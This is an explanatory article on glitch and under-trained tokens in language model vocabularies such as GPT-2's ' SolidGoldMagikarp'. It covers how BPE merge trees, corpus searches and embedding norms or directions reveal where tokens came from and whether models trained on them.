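# Working out what tokens in a language model's vocabulary do: methods and their reliability

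## Tokens, embeddings and what it means for a token to have a function

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. Each model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary, and every entry is a string of characters or bytes with its own number. Most entries are easy to recognise as common words, word endings, digits or punctuation, but some have no obvious purpose. Entry 43453 in the vocabulary of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, is " SolidGoldMagikarp", including the leading space. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) report in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that they found it and dozens of similar entries while clustering token vectors. OpenAI kept the same 50,257 entries for GPT-3, and in early 2023 ChatGPT could not repeat the string. When asked to, it answered "distribute", according to an archived thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023).

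The question of what such a token does covers several things that need separate evidence. Knowing how a model turns text into numbers and back helps explain why.

### From text to token numbers

A program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. The usual way to build its vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to words. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbours in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new entry, and counts again. The sample they print with their code contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. If we ignore the mark they put at the end of each word, the first three merges are:

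1. "e" and "s" are neighbours nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". ("s" and "t" tie with them; the code takes the pair it met first.) The new entry is "es".
2. "es" and "t" are now neighbours nine times. The new entry is "est".
3. "l" and "o" are neighbours seven times. The new entry is "lo".

The vocabulary now holds the ten original letters and three merged entries. A new word goes through the same merges in the same order, so "lowest", which is not in the sample, becomes "lo", "w", "est". The entry "es" stays in the vocabulary even though every "es" in the sample is now part of "est".

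How a tokenizer splits a string also depends on the text around it. Reddit puts "u/" before usernames, and *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* shows that GPT-2's tokenizer splits "u/SolidGoldMagikarp" into "u", "/", "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". A text can therefore contain the name many times without containing token 43453, the single token for the name.

### From token numbers to vectors and back

Inside the model, a token is a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 768 in the smallest GPT-2. The input embeddings form a table with one row per vocabulary entry, and the model looks up token 43453 by copying its row. This lookup doesn't use the token's spelling, so the row contains the information that the string includes "Gold" only if training happened to put it there.

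The model's layers then update the vector at each position, using the vectors at earlier positions. To predict the next token, the model takes the final vector $h$ at the last position, normalises it, and compares it with a set of output embeddings, one vector $u_i$ for each token $i$. The score of token $i$ is

$$s_i = \mathrm{LN}(h)\cdot u_i$$

Exponentiating the scores and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities $p_i$.

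LN is layer normalisation. It subtracts from $h$ the mean of its components, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each component by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. (Many newer models leave out the subtraction and the constant.) The overall length of $h$ therefore does not affect the scores. The learned constant $\beta$ adds $\beta\cdot u_i$ to the score of token $i$ whatever the text, so each token has a fixed bias. In GPT-2 this bias is most positive for words like "the" and "and" and most negative for rare entries, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", as McCormick (2025) notes. McCormick also warns that the normalisation must be chosen carefully when comparing other vectors in the model with the vocabulary. GPT-2 also normalises at the start of every layer, so even the first layer never works on the raw row from the table.

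The input and output embeddings can be one table or two. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, recommended sharing one table, which saves parameters and improved the models they tested. Models that share a table have tied embeddings. These include GPT-2 and many smaller current models, such as Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 (*Kronecker Embeddings*, 2026). Larger models mostly keep two tables. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, use one table up to 4 billion parameters and two from 8 billion upwards.

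Tying matters a great deal for opaque tokens, because training treats the two tables differently. After each prediction, training changes every output embedding in proportion to

$$-(p_i - y_i)\,x$$

where $x$ is the normalised final vector and $y_i$ is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all others. Suppose token $i$ never comes next anywhere in the training text. Then $y_i$ is always 0, and every step pushes $u_i$ a little further away from $x$, until $p_i$ is almost nothing. All absent tokens get this same push, so their output embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, use that shared direction to find them. An input embedding, by contrast, learns from the text only when its token is there. The row of an absent token stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers apply weight decay,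 a steady pull on the weights towards zero.

In a tied model, a token absent from the training data has one embedding row, shared by input and output, and only gradients from the output side update it. When someone puts the token in a prompt, the first layer receives a vector that training adjusted to keep the token out of the output. The layer was never trained on that vector as input.

Tokens in general show a milder version of the same imbalance. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model. After fitting the best linear map between tables, they measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The tied table's average similarity was 0.719 with the untied model's output table and 0.525 with its input table. The size of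 this gap is uncertain because they had only one run of each kind, on different versions of the training data, but a comparison of two other models gave the same ordering. The mention of a "token's embedding" is therefore ambiguous unless an investigator knows which table it came from and whether the model has a second one.

### Why some entries go unlearned

Developers first build the tokenizer on one collection of text, often a smaller one, and then train the model on another. A string can be common enough in the first collection to become a token but hardly occur in the second. This seems to have happened with " SolidGoldMagikarp". *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces the string to a user of r/counting, a Reddit forum where members post ever-larger whole numbers. Several other GPT-2 tokens also come from the forum's most prolific posters. The " SolidGoldMagikarp" token never appears in OpenWebText,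 a public recreation of GPT-2's training data.

The recreation may not match the original, however, and Land and Bartolo's tests gave more mixed results. They confirmed the token as under-trained, meaning that the model rarely or never saw it during training, in GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models whose developers reused GPT-2's tokenizer. They did not confirm it in GPT-2 itself. Reusing a tokenizer with different training data seems to cause more of the problem. The tests confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was built from the model's own training dataset, but 178 in OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer with different training data.

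### Kinds of opaque token

Under-trained strings like this one are the best-known kind. Many of those in GPT-2 come from game logs and the back ends of online shops. The mix depends on the text collected to build the tokenizer. *From Where Words Come* (2026) attributes 44% of those in the code model StarCoder2 to variable names and their parts, while most in CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder are non-Latin words or characters. Newer vocabularies also have odd entries. Willison (2025) relays the example of " Nameeee" in DeepSeek's models. When asked to repeat it, the models treated it as an emoji or a mathematical expression. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that such tokens are still too seldom identified, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) attempts to repair them in models that have already been trained.

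Fragment tokens are pieces that BPE creates while building longer tokens and then keeps in the vocabulary, like "es" in the toy example. Sennrich and colleagues found "safeguar" in their own vocabulary, although every occurrence in the training text had been merged into "safeguard". GPT-2 has " practition", which appears in 13 of OpenWebText's 20,610 files, compared with 9,942 for " practitioner". Many fragments are also under-trained, but the model may learn something from even a few occurrences. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that "ortunately", which appears in 14 files, behaved strangely in GPT-2, while " volunte", which appears in 34, did not.

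Developers add control tokens by hand to mark structure. Google's Gemma models have one that opens a turn in a conversation and another that closes it. The strings of these tokens look odd, but the developers know what they are for. Vocabularies also contain control tokens that the developers reserved but never used. Jamba, a model from AI21, has 1,542 untrained control tokens, and its only trained one is the start-of-text marker.

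Researchers have also begun to create new tokens for specific purposes. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed adding an entry to the vocabulary, freezing the rest of the model, and training only the new vector. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Gemma-3-4B-IT in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They put the new token into requests of the form "give me a … answer" and trained its vector on replies with a chosen property. One token stood for single-sentence answers. The model's replies averaged 42.9 sentences without it, while the training examples averaged 1.2. Using the trained token closed 98% of that gap.

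The last kind of token looks normal. In the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, the working text a model produces before its answer, readers have found "marinade", "disclaim" and "overshadow" in places where the dictionary meaning makes no sense. These are common English words, so there is little reason to suspect that the models had too little training on them. If they have a function there, it has drifted from their ordinary use, and the vocabulary list would not show this.

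### Source, exposure, content and effect

Someone who claims to have worked out what a token does may mean any of four things. These are easy to confuse because each sounds like an explanation.

A token's source is where its string came from, and its exposure is how much the model trained on it. Knowing the source doesn't tell us the exposure. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a Reddit username, and " petertodd" is also an online handle, probably that of a cryptocurrency developer. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* gives " petertodd" a count of 29 in OpenWebText and " SolidGoldMagikarp" a count of zero.

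Exposure in turn does not determine content, the information that the embedding carries. Lopardo and colleagues followed both tables of the untied OLMo-1B through the first 20,000 training steps. By then the output embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input embeddings. Both tables had been trained on the same text with the same token counts, yet the output embeddings had changed much more. A token with no exposure can still have content, because its output embedding comes to encode that it is never the right prediction.

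A token's effect is what it changes in the model's output. Content, at least in the sense of a word's ordinary meaning, is a poor guide to effect. Hewitt and colleagues trained another token to produce long answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. Gemma offered plausible words such as "extensive" and "lengthy", but when the researchers replaced the trained token in the prompt with the first synonym, replies did not get longer. For the single-sentence token, one suggested synonym was "lack", which to a human reader has nothing to do with brevity. Yet asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

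A token's frequency in text doesn't reliably show whether a model can use it. *Glitch Token Catalog* lists ".[" among GPT-2's glitch tokens, which are tokens that fail simple tests such as being repeated back, although it occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 OpenWebText files. A token's role as input can also differ completely from its role as output. Land and Bartolo found clear signs that Jamba had trained on its start-of-text marker, yet the highest probability they could get the model to assign it as output was about one in a hundred million.

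A token has a function only within a particular model. Rumbelow and Watkins prompted three models that share GPT-2's vocabulary to repeat 85 anomalous tokens. The smallest GPT-2 repeated 18, the largest GPT-2 repeated 43, and GPT-J, which is bigger than either, repeated 17. All three could do the task in general, since they repeated at least 89 of 100 nonsense strings. Closely related models differ too. In the 2023 thread, text-davinci-003 answered " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute" and its predecessor text-davinci-002 answered with "disperse", reliably enough that the poster used such replies to work out which base model an instruction-trained model came from. A claim that " SolidGoldMagikarp" means "distribute" is therefore incomplete unless it names the model.

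## Identifying a token and tracing its source

The first checks on a token whose purpose is unclear need only the tokenizer. Developers often publish it even when they keep the model private, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their costs. These checks take minutes and are enough to explain many odd-looking tokens.

### Decoding and re-encoding

An investigator starts by turning the token's number back into a string. This sometimes fails because many tokenizers run BPE on bytes instead of characters, so some tokens hold only part of a character. UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses one byte for an English letter but three for most Chinese characters and four for most emoji, so a token might hold only the first two bytes of a Chinese character. Such tokens look like gibberish on a screen, but they are just another kind of fragment. Land and Bartolo list them separately.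 They also point out that UTF-8 text never contains the byte values 245 to 255, so a token for one of those bytes is a useful example of an untrained token.

If the token does decode, the next step is to run the string back through the tokenizer and check that it produces the same number. If it doesn't, the token is unreachable, which means no ordinary text produces it. The usual causes are configuration errors and clashes between entries that BPE learned and entries that developers added by hand. Cohere's Command R models have over 1,400 emoji tokens that fail this test, and their weights suggest that the models never trained on any of them. But the test applies only to the current tokenizer, so a token that fails it may still have appeared in training. OLMo has more than 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, and many of them did occur in its training data, partly because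 of a breaking change in the tokenizer software.

Control tokens usually have names in angle or square brackets, so a simple pattern search finds most of them. The brackets show what the developers intended, which can differ from what happened in training. Land and Bartolo expected mask tokens, which mark a hidden word, to be completely untrained, but these tokens seem to have appeared in the training data of several models, probably because the same strings are written as plain text in code and guides about language models.

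### Finding leftovers in the merge tree

Passing the round trip shows only that some text can produce a token. " TheNitrome", entry 42,089 in GPT-2's vocabulary, passes, yet text almost never produces it. The merge tree, which records the two entries that BPE joined to make each new one, shows why. Many tokenizers come with a list of these merges. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Data Mixture Inference* that an investigator can rebuild a missing list from the vocabulary alone, provided the entries are in order of creation. Encoding each token's string using only the merges that came before it leaves two pieces, which are the token's parents.

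For this family the last two merges are:

1. " The" and "Nitrome" become " TheNitrome" (42,089).
2. " TheNitrome" and "Fan" become " TheNitromeFan" (42,090).

The consecutive numbers imply that " TheNitrome" almost never occurred without "Fan". Suppose " TheNitrome" occurred $c$ times when BPE created it, and "Fan" came next $c'$ of those times. BPE merged this pair at the next step, so $c'$ was the highest count remaining. Successive merges this deep in the vocabulary have almost equal counts, so $c - c'$ must have been close to zero. "Nitrome" is also the name of a video game developer, so it occurred on its own a little more often, and its number is 23 places lower.

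*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* proposes using such gaps to spot likely glitch tokens from the vocabulary alone, and gives these numbers and file counts from OpenWebText:

| Token | Number | Files containing it (of 20,610) |
|---|---|---|
| "Nitrome" | 42,066 | 8 |
| " TheNitrome" | 42,089 | 0 |
| " TheNitromeFan" | 42,090 | 0 |
| "GoldMagikarp" | 42,202 | 0 |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 43,453 | 0 |
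| " practition" | 17,629 | 13 |
| " practitioners" | 24,068 | 14,646 |
| " practitioner" | 32,110 | 9,942 |

A wide gap is harder to interpret. "GoldMagikarp" is 1,251 places before " SolidGoldMagikarp", so it must have occurred fairly often without " Solid" directly before it. The reason is probably Reddit's "u/" prefix, because "u/SolidGoldMagikarp" has no space before "Solid" and so contains the shorter token but not the longer one. " practition" is a leftover despite a gap of more than 6,000. Its occurrences were divided between the singular and the plural, so each form was less frequent than " practition" and was added to the vocabulary later.

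Corpus counts settle such cases better than number gaps. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, use the ratio

$$R = \frac{F_1}{F_1 + F_2}$$

where $F_1$ is how often the token occurs in the tokenized text and $F_2$ is how often the tokens built from it occur. If we put in the file counts above as a rough substitute, " practition" gets about 0.0005. A low ratio alone would also catch pieces with a use of their own, such as "re" or "import". To keep these, Sun and colleagues calculate the entropy of the tokens on each side, a measure of how varied they are, and take the lower of the two values. "re" can precede almost anything, while " includ" precedes little except "e", "ed", "es" and "ing". By this test, leftovers make up between 4% (BLOOM) and 10% (Gemma-3) of the tokens made only of basic Latin characters in six current vocabularies. The comparison between models is loose, because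 the thresholds differ between two groups of tokenizers.

Some published tokenizers list several ways to build the same token. Llama 3's merge list, for example, has three ways to build " the". Hayase and colleagues argue that only one way of building each token can ever apply, and a check on a large amount of text supported this. Sun and colleagues are more cautious with such tokens and count whichever merges the tokenizer actually performs.

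Leftover tokens still appear in unusual text. Most of the files with " practition" contain misspellings, rare forms like "practitioning", or words broken across lines. One has "practitionerr", which GPT-2 splits into " practition" and "err". The merge that makes "err" (8,056) comes long before the one that makes " practitioner" (32,110), so by then the "er" is already part of "err".

### Searching for the source

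The merge tree shows that " TheNitrome" is a by-product of " TheNitromeFan", but not how that name became frequent enough to get a vocabulary entry. To learn that, an investigator has to find the text that contained the name. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training data, so people search OpenWebText instead.

The right way to find a token's source is to search for its string, and searching for "practition" finds every page that mentions a practitioner. Estimating exposure to the token requires tokenizing the pages and then counting entry 17,629. That count finds the 13 files.

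Checking how a token's occurrences are spread across documents also helps trace its source. GPT-2's entry 35,496 is 64 garbled characters, alternating between "Ã" and "Â". *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports 9,468 instances in OpenWebText, all from archive.org, where a single page has 200,000 such characters in a row. BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from, so one website can be enough to create a token.

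OpenWebText has no instance of " TheNitromeFan", but a web search shows that it is the username of another prolific poster on r/counting. "davidjl" is the start of davidjl123, a username from the same forum. Minecraft crash logs contain "ForgeModLoader" and "MpServer". A saved game from Kerbal Space Program, uploaded to GitHub, contains "srfN", "istg" and "sqor". The source code of an online shop's page for a dress contains "isSpecialOrderable", "quickShipAvailable" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". These matches show where the strings occur now. They make it likely that OpenAI's data had similar pages, though not that it had these particular ones.

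When a search finds nothing useful, the model's completions can suggest where a token came from. GPT-2 almost always continues "assetsadobe" with the rest of an image address from nature.org, the site of the US Nature Conservancy. People had first guessed that this token came from Adobe's design software and that "natureconservancy" came from a Canadian charity. Both tokens have numbers close to 41,380, as we'd expect if they occurred equally often in the same addresses. Without the completions, this would be weak evidence, because neighbouring tokens have similar frequencies but can come from unrelated sources. For example, " fundamentalist" and "Mario" are both within 230 places of " TheNitromeFan".

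StarCoder2 allows a much firmer answer, since its developers published the data they used to build the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo traced several under-trained tokens to single documents:

- Several long tokens of run-together Latin filler text come from a file that demonstrates how long a variable name can be in Java.
- "BjKPZFq" comes from a document with base-64 strings, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits.
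- "Ostschwizertütsch", which refers to eastern Swiss German, comes from a list of solutions for a version of the word game Wordle.

They suggest limiting how much any one document can add to a pair's count. In other models the source may be a processing error. The Yi model has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because some step removed the backslash from "\n", the code for a new line.

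### Inferring the tokenizer's data from its vocabulary

Most developers don't publish this data, but the vocabulary itself contains statistical evidence about it. Hayase and colleagues use the order of the merges to estimate how much of the data belonged to each language or type of text. At every step, the pair that BPE merged must have been the most frequent one. If $\alpha_i$ is the unknown share of category $i$, and $c_{i,p}$ is how often pair $p$ occurs in a sample of that category after all earlier merges, then the merged pair $m$ satisfies

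$$\sum_i \alpha_i c_{i,m} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i c_{i,p}$$

for every other pair $p$. As an invented example, suppose the data has only code and prose. Pair A occurs 6 times per thousand bytes of code and never in prose, while pair B occurs 2 times in code and 4 times in prose. If BPE merged A first, then $6\alpha \ge 2\alpha + 4(1-\alpha)$, so code made up at least half of the data. Thousands of merges give thousands of such limits. The samples never match the real data exactly, so the limits conflict slightly, and a linear program finds the shares that violate them least.

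To measure the method's accuracy, Hayase and colleagues trained 100 tokenizers for each setting on known mixtures. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with around 9 points for assigning each vocabulary entry to a language and counting. Kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, are harder to tell apart, and the error for them was about 1.3 points. The method also needs samples that resemble the tokenizer's training text. When the tokenizers were trained on web pages but the samples came from Wikipedia, the error for ten languages rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

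Applied to real tokenizers, the method estimates that GPT-2's data was 99% English, GPT-3.5's was 63% code, and GPT-4o's was 39% non-English text. These figures describe each dataset as a whole, but an investigator with one strange token usually wants something more specific.

In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to use individual tokens to estimate how much of a certain kind of text was in a model's training data. They studied the GPT-4o vocabulary, which OpenAI also uses for GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss models. A panel of six experts classed 773 of its Chinese tokens longer than two characters, or 46.6%, as polluted. More than half of these come from online gambling, and most of the rest from pornography. The panel found no such tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary.

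Their method relies on more frequent tokens getting lower numbers. They trained tokenizers on open datasets, plotted frequency against token number on logarithmic scales, and fitted straight lines to the middle, upper edge and lower edge of the data. These lines can then be used to estimate a range of likely frequencies for a token in a closed model from its number. On three of four test datasets, ranges fitted on other datasets contained the true frequency of at least 96% of the tokens, but on the fourth, Dolma, they did so for only 60–69%. They also used the middle line to estimate the polluted share of the Chinese text in mC4, a public web dataset, and got 3.13%, compared with a true value of 2.14%.

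For GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues examined entry 185,946, the Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film actress, and estimated that related pages made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into an open dataset at that rate, BPE assigned the name entry 181,497, close to the real one. This supports the arithmetic, but only OpenAI could confirm the result. The researchers also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello", entry 188,633. Their formula weights each token by its length in bytes, and because the name has five characters and the greeting two, length alone accounts for a factor of 2.5. The ratio can't reflect occurrences alone, because tokens with such similar entry numbers have similar frequencies.

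Another group of methods tests whether a particular website was in the tokenizer's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) tried this on 4,133 websites, half of which were in the data. They trained 96 more tokenizers on random selections of the sites and looked for tokens that appeared only when a given site was included. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, their best method had an AUC of 0.771, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the order of merges scored 0.495, no better than chance, because one website hardly changes the counts of common pairs. Merge order does show a whole language's share of the data, since a language changes the counts of many such pairs.

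Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why rare tokens are the informative ones. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to enter the vocabulary. If the rest of the data has 50,000, the token would exist with or without the website, so it is no evidence that the website was included. If the rest has 400 and the website has 700, the token exists only because of the website. A score based on rare tokens reached 0.875 on the same test. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of the absent sites, it detected 36.8% of those that were present. Most of the sites present therefore went undetected at that setting, even though the test was favourable because Jain and colleagues could draw on the same pool of websites as the tokenizer.

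### Where tracing misleads

All of this is evidence about the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Estimates by Hayase and colleagues suggest that the two differ for Llama. They put the tokenizer's data at 23% books and 11% web pages, whereas Meta reported 4.5% books and 82% web text for the model. Such estimates are least accurate for kinds of English text, but their errors are too small to explain a gap of about 70 points in web text. People often treat evidence about the tokenizer's data as evidence about the model's. Tong and colleagues do so when they argue that "davidjl" can reveal whose posts a model trained on, and they list Llama's tokenizer as built from Llama's training data.

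Developers also reuse other developers' vocabularies. Meta built Llama 3's by taking 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer and adding about 28,000. The reused tokens come from text in OpenAI's data, which Meta may never have had. It is also unclear whether OpenAI trained its models on the pages that produced the Chinese gambling tokens. It may have built the tokenizer on unfiltered pages and removed them before training. The vocabulary would be the same either way, so settling the question requires evidence from the weights, which are public for gpt-oss.

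A string can also have several sources, so it is worth looking further even after finding a striking one. "oreAnd" is part of "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", but it also occurs in "IgnoreAndReturn", a function name from a software-testing tool. One token in the GPT-4o vocabulary means "green grass", and the panel classed it as polluted only after a search engine showed that it is also the name of a pornographic app.

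Knowing a token's source does not establish what the token does. For example, *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that prompting GPT-2 with usernames from r/counting failed to produce any counting. The names did lead to text that reads like Reddit comments, but the paper gives only a few examples and no comparison with an ordinary username. It also prints the prompts without their leading spaces. If the spaces were missing from the actual prompts, GPT-2 received the tokens "The", "Nitrome" and "Fan" instead of token 42,090.

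## Using the weights to tell whether a token was trained

A model's embedding tables can help show whether it trained on a token, because training changes a token's row differently depending on whether the token occurred in the training data. Land and Bartolo built two scores, called indicators, from this difference. The indicator is the length of the input embedding for models with separate input and output tables, and the direction of the output embedding for tied models. Either one ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least suspect without running the model.

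### The length of the input embedding

The length, or norm, of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared components. An input embedding gets a gradient only when its token is in the text. But AdamW, the usual training algorithm, also applies weight decay at every step, multiplying each row by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. If a token never occurs, its row only shrinks, and after $T$ steps its norm is

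$$\|e^{(T)}\| = \|e^{(0)}\| \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\eta_t\lambda)$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the row's norm. After 100,000 steps, $0.99997^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of the starting norm remains. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training. If its average is half the peak, the exponent is $-1.5$ and about 22% remains.

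Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this formula in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*. They trained four small models on a vocabulary in which 500 tokens never occurred. In the model with separate input and output tables and weight decay on both, all 500 input rows shrank exactly as predicted, to about 41% of their starting norm after 3,000 steps. The output rows of the same tokens kept a normal length. When they tied the tables or turned off decay for the embeddings, none of the rows shrank toward zero.

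They then looked at OLMoE, an open model trained for much longer, about 1.2 million steps. Under its published settings, an untouched row should shrink by a factor of roughly $e^{-26}$ to $e^{-27}$. The model has 251 rows with near-zero norms, 250 of them between $3.23\times10^{-12}$ and $3.50\times10^{-12}$, about what the formula gives. None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, and every token that did occur had a row with a norm of at least 0.11.

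The sample alone would be weak evidence because it covers only one part in 14,000 of the data. A token that occurs 10,000 times, spread evenly through the data, would be missing from such a sample about half the time. The norms are much stronger evidence. They differ by only 1.6% across the 250 rows, which is the spread that random starting values alone produce, so it is unlikely that any of the rows received a meaningful update.

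Liu and colleagues searched 291 open repositories for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input norm is below one millionth. They found such tokens in 67 of 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones. Many look normal, such as pieces of Telugu and Basque words in Nvidia's Nemotron models and Mongolian words in Falcon-H1. In the base version of Kimi-Linear, the tokens found include the marker that opens a user's turn, which a developer would need when training the model to chat.

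The norm also affects what the model receives when someone uses the token. Many models divide each vector by its typical component size before the first layer, after adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero:

$$\tilde h = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2/d + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of components, and each model also multiplies the result by learned weights. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, a row of length $10^{-12}$ stays close to zero, so the token contributes almost nothing of its own, and attention fills its position with information from earlier tokens. If a row's components instead shrink from a typical size of 0.02 to 5% of that, or 0.001, the division brings them back to about 0.7, compared with 1 for a normal token. The first layer then receives a random direction at nearly full strength. Two untrained tokens can therefore behave quite differently depending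 on how long training lasted.

### The direction of the output embedding

In a tied model the output side keeps updating the row, so its length says little. Land and Bartolo use its direction instead. With plain gradient descent, the output embedding of a token that never comes next ends up at

$$u_i^{(T)} = u_i^{(0)} - \eta\sum_t p_{i,t}\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the model's normalised final vector at step $t$ and $p_{i,t}$ is the probability it wrongly gave the token. All absent tokens face the same vectors $x_t$. If they also get similar probabilities, the sum is nearly the same for each of them, and we can write each row as $u_i = c + r_i$, a shared part plus its own random start.

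Random vectors with hundreds of components are almost perpendicular to each other, so they mostly cancel in an average. The average over a set of $n$ tokens known to be unused is therefore close to $c$:

$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} u_k$$

The indicator is the cosine distance between a token's row and this reference:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{u_i\cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

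If the shared part is twice as long as the random start, an unused token has a cosine similarity of $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$ with the reference, so its cosine distance is 0.11. A token whose embedding points in an unrelated direction has a distance of about 1.

This derivation does not show that the shared part grows long enough to matter. Under plain gradient descent it might not, because the row almost stops moving as $p_i$ falls towards zero. But AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so small gradients can still cause large steps. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) describes this effect for a model's per-token bias, where a token that has not appeared recently gets a large scaling factor.

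The same paper proves that the average of all output embeddings does not move under simpler optimizers, whose steps are weighted sums of past gradients, because the probabilities and the correct answers both sum to 1 and the gradients across all tokens therefore cancel. The absent tokens therefore drift relative to the rest of the table. Adaptive optimizers and tying can break this balance, and in Google's Gemma models all the embeddings point in rather similar directions. Adding the same vector to every output embedding shifts every score equally and leaves the predictions unchanged, but it makes cosine distances less informative. Land and Bartolo tried to correct for this by subtracting the average embedding or by removing the main shared direction. For Gemma 2B, they confirmed 3,161 tokens as under-trained without a correction, 3,310 after subtracting the average, and 2,889 after removing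 the shared direction. Neither correction helped consistently across models, so they kept the uncorrected version.

More recent evidence also supports a shared direction. *To See the Unseen* (2026) compares the 99 deliberately unused tokens in Gemma 3 with 100 randomly chosen used ones, and finds that the unused tokens are more alike than the used ones in all four model sizes. This similarity may make them harder to use later. When the researchers fine-tuned the 1B model on logic problems, it needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with unused tokens as the symbols, but only about 500 with adjectives or letters.

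The main practical difficulty is that the investigator must already know some unused tokens. The usual choices are reserved control tokens, bytes that UTF-8 never uses, and padding rows that developers add to round up the table's size. Researchers who train their own models can add unused tokens themselves. *MUTANT* (2025) describes adding dummy tokens to a tied model and looking for the entries nearest to their average. *From Where Words Come* uses three reserved tokens in the same way. It says their embeddings do not change during training, but this can be true only if the input table is separate from the output table and has no weight decay.

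### How well the ranking works

OLMo v1.7 is a good test case because its developers shared token counts for the training data. Land and Bartolo found that their indicators correlated strongly with these counts, both for tokens missing from the data and for those that appeared most often, and across the range between. They also prompted the model to repeat individual tokens, and counted a token as confirmed under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt.

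When they ran this check on 49,575 tokens, it confirmed 191. When they ran it only on the 993 tokens with the lowest input norms, about 2% of the vocabulary, it confirmed 175. From these figures we can work out how much the ranking helps:

| Group | Tested | Confirmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 49,575 | 191 | 0.39% |
| Most suspect 2% | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| The rest | 48,582 | 16 | 0.03% |

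The short list contains 92% of the confirmed tokens, and a token on it is about 46 times as likely to fail as one picked at random. The choice of indicator makes little difference for this model, since the versions based on output embeddings led to between 177 and 179 confirmed tokens.

Even so, more than four out of five tokens on the list passed the check. Some of these may be rare tokens that the model can still repeat, in which case the indicator correctly identified them as rarely seen in training, and the check measured something else. Every token with the very lowest norms failed. An investigator should therefore look for a separate cluster at the bottom of the ranking and treat the 2% cutoff as a limit on how many tokens to test. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens within the cutoff failed, so many tokens outside it would probably fail too.

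### The same vocabulary in different models

Models that share a vocabulary have tokens with the same sources, so any difference between them must come from training, from the model itself, or from the test. Land and Bartolo tested several such groups:

| Vocabulary | Model | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 999 | 49 |
| | GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 |
| | Phi-2 | 999 | 103 |
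| | GPT-J | 999 | 200 |
| Gemma | Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 |
| | Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Command R | Command R+ | 5,012 | 75 |
| | Command R | 5,012 | 306 |

GPT-J has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL, which fits the idea that its training data was less like the text behind the tokenizer. The Gemma and Command R pairs are harder to explain this way because each pair comes from one developer. In both pairs, the larger model has about a quarter as many confirmed tokens as the smaller one, which might reflect more training or a better ability to repeat rare tokens. Size alone doesn't predict the count, since GPT-2 XL has more than GPT-2 Medium, and Llama 2 70B has 32 while the 7B version has 20. The count depends both on how much a model was trained on the tokens and on how well it can repeat rare ones, and these figures can't separate the two.

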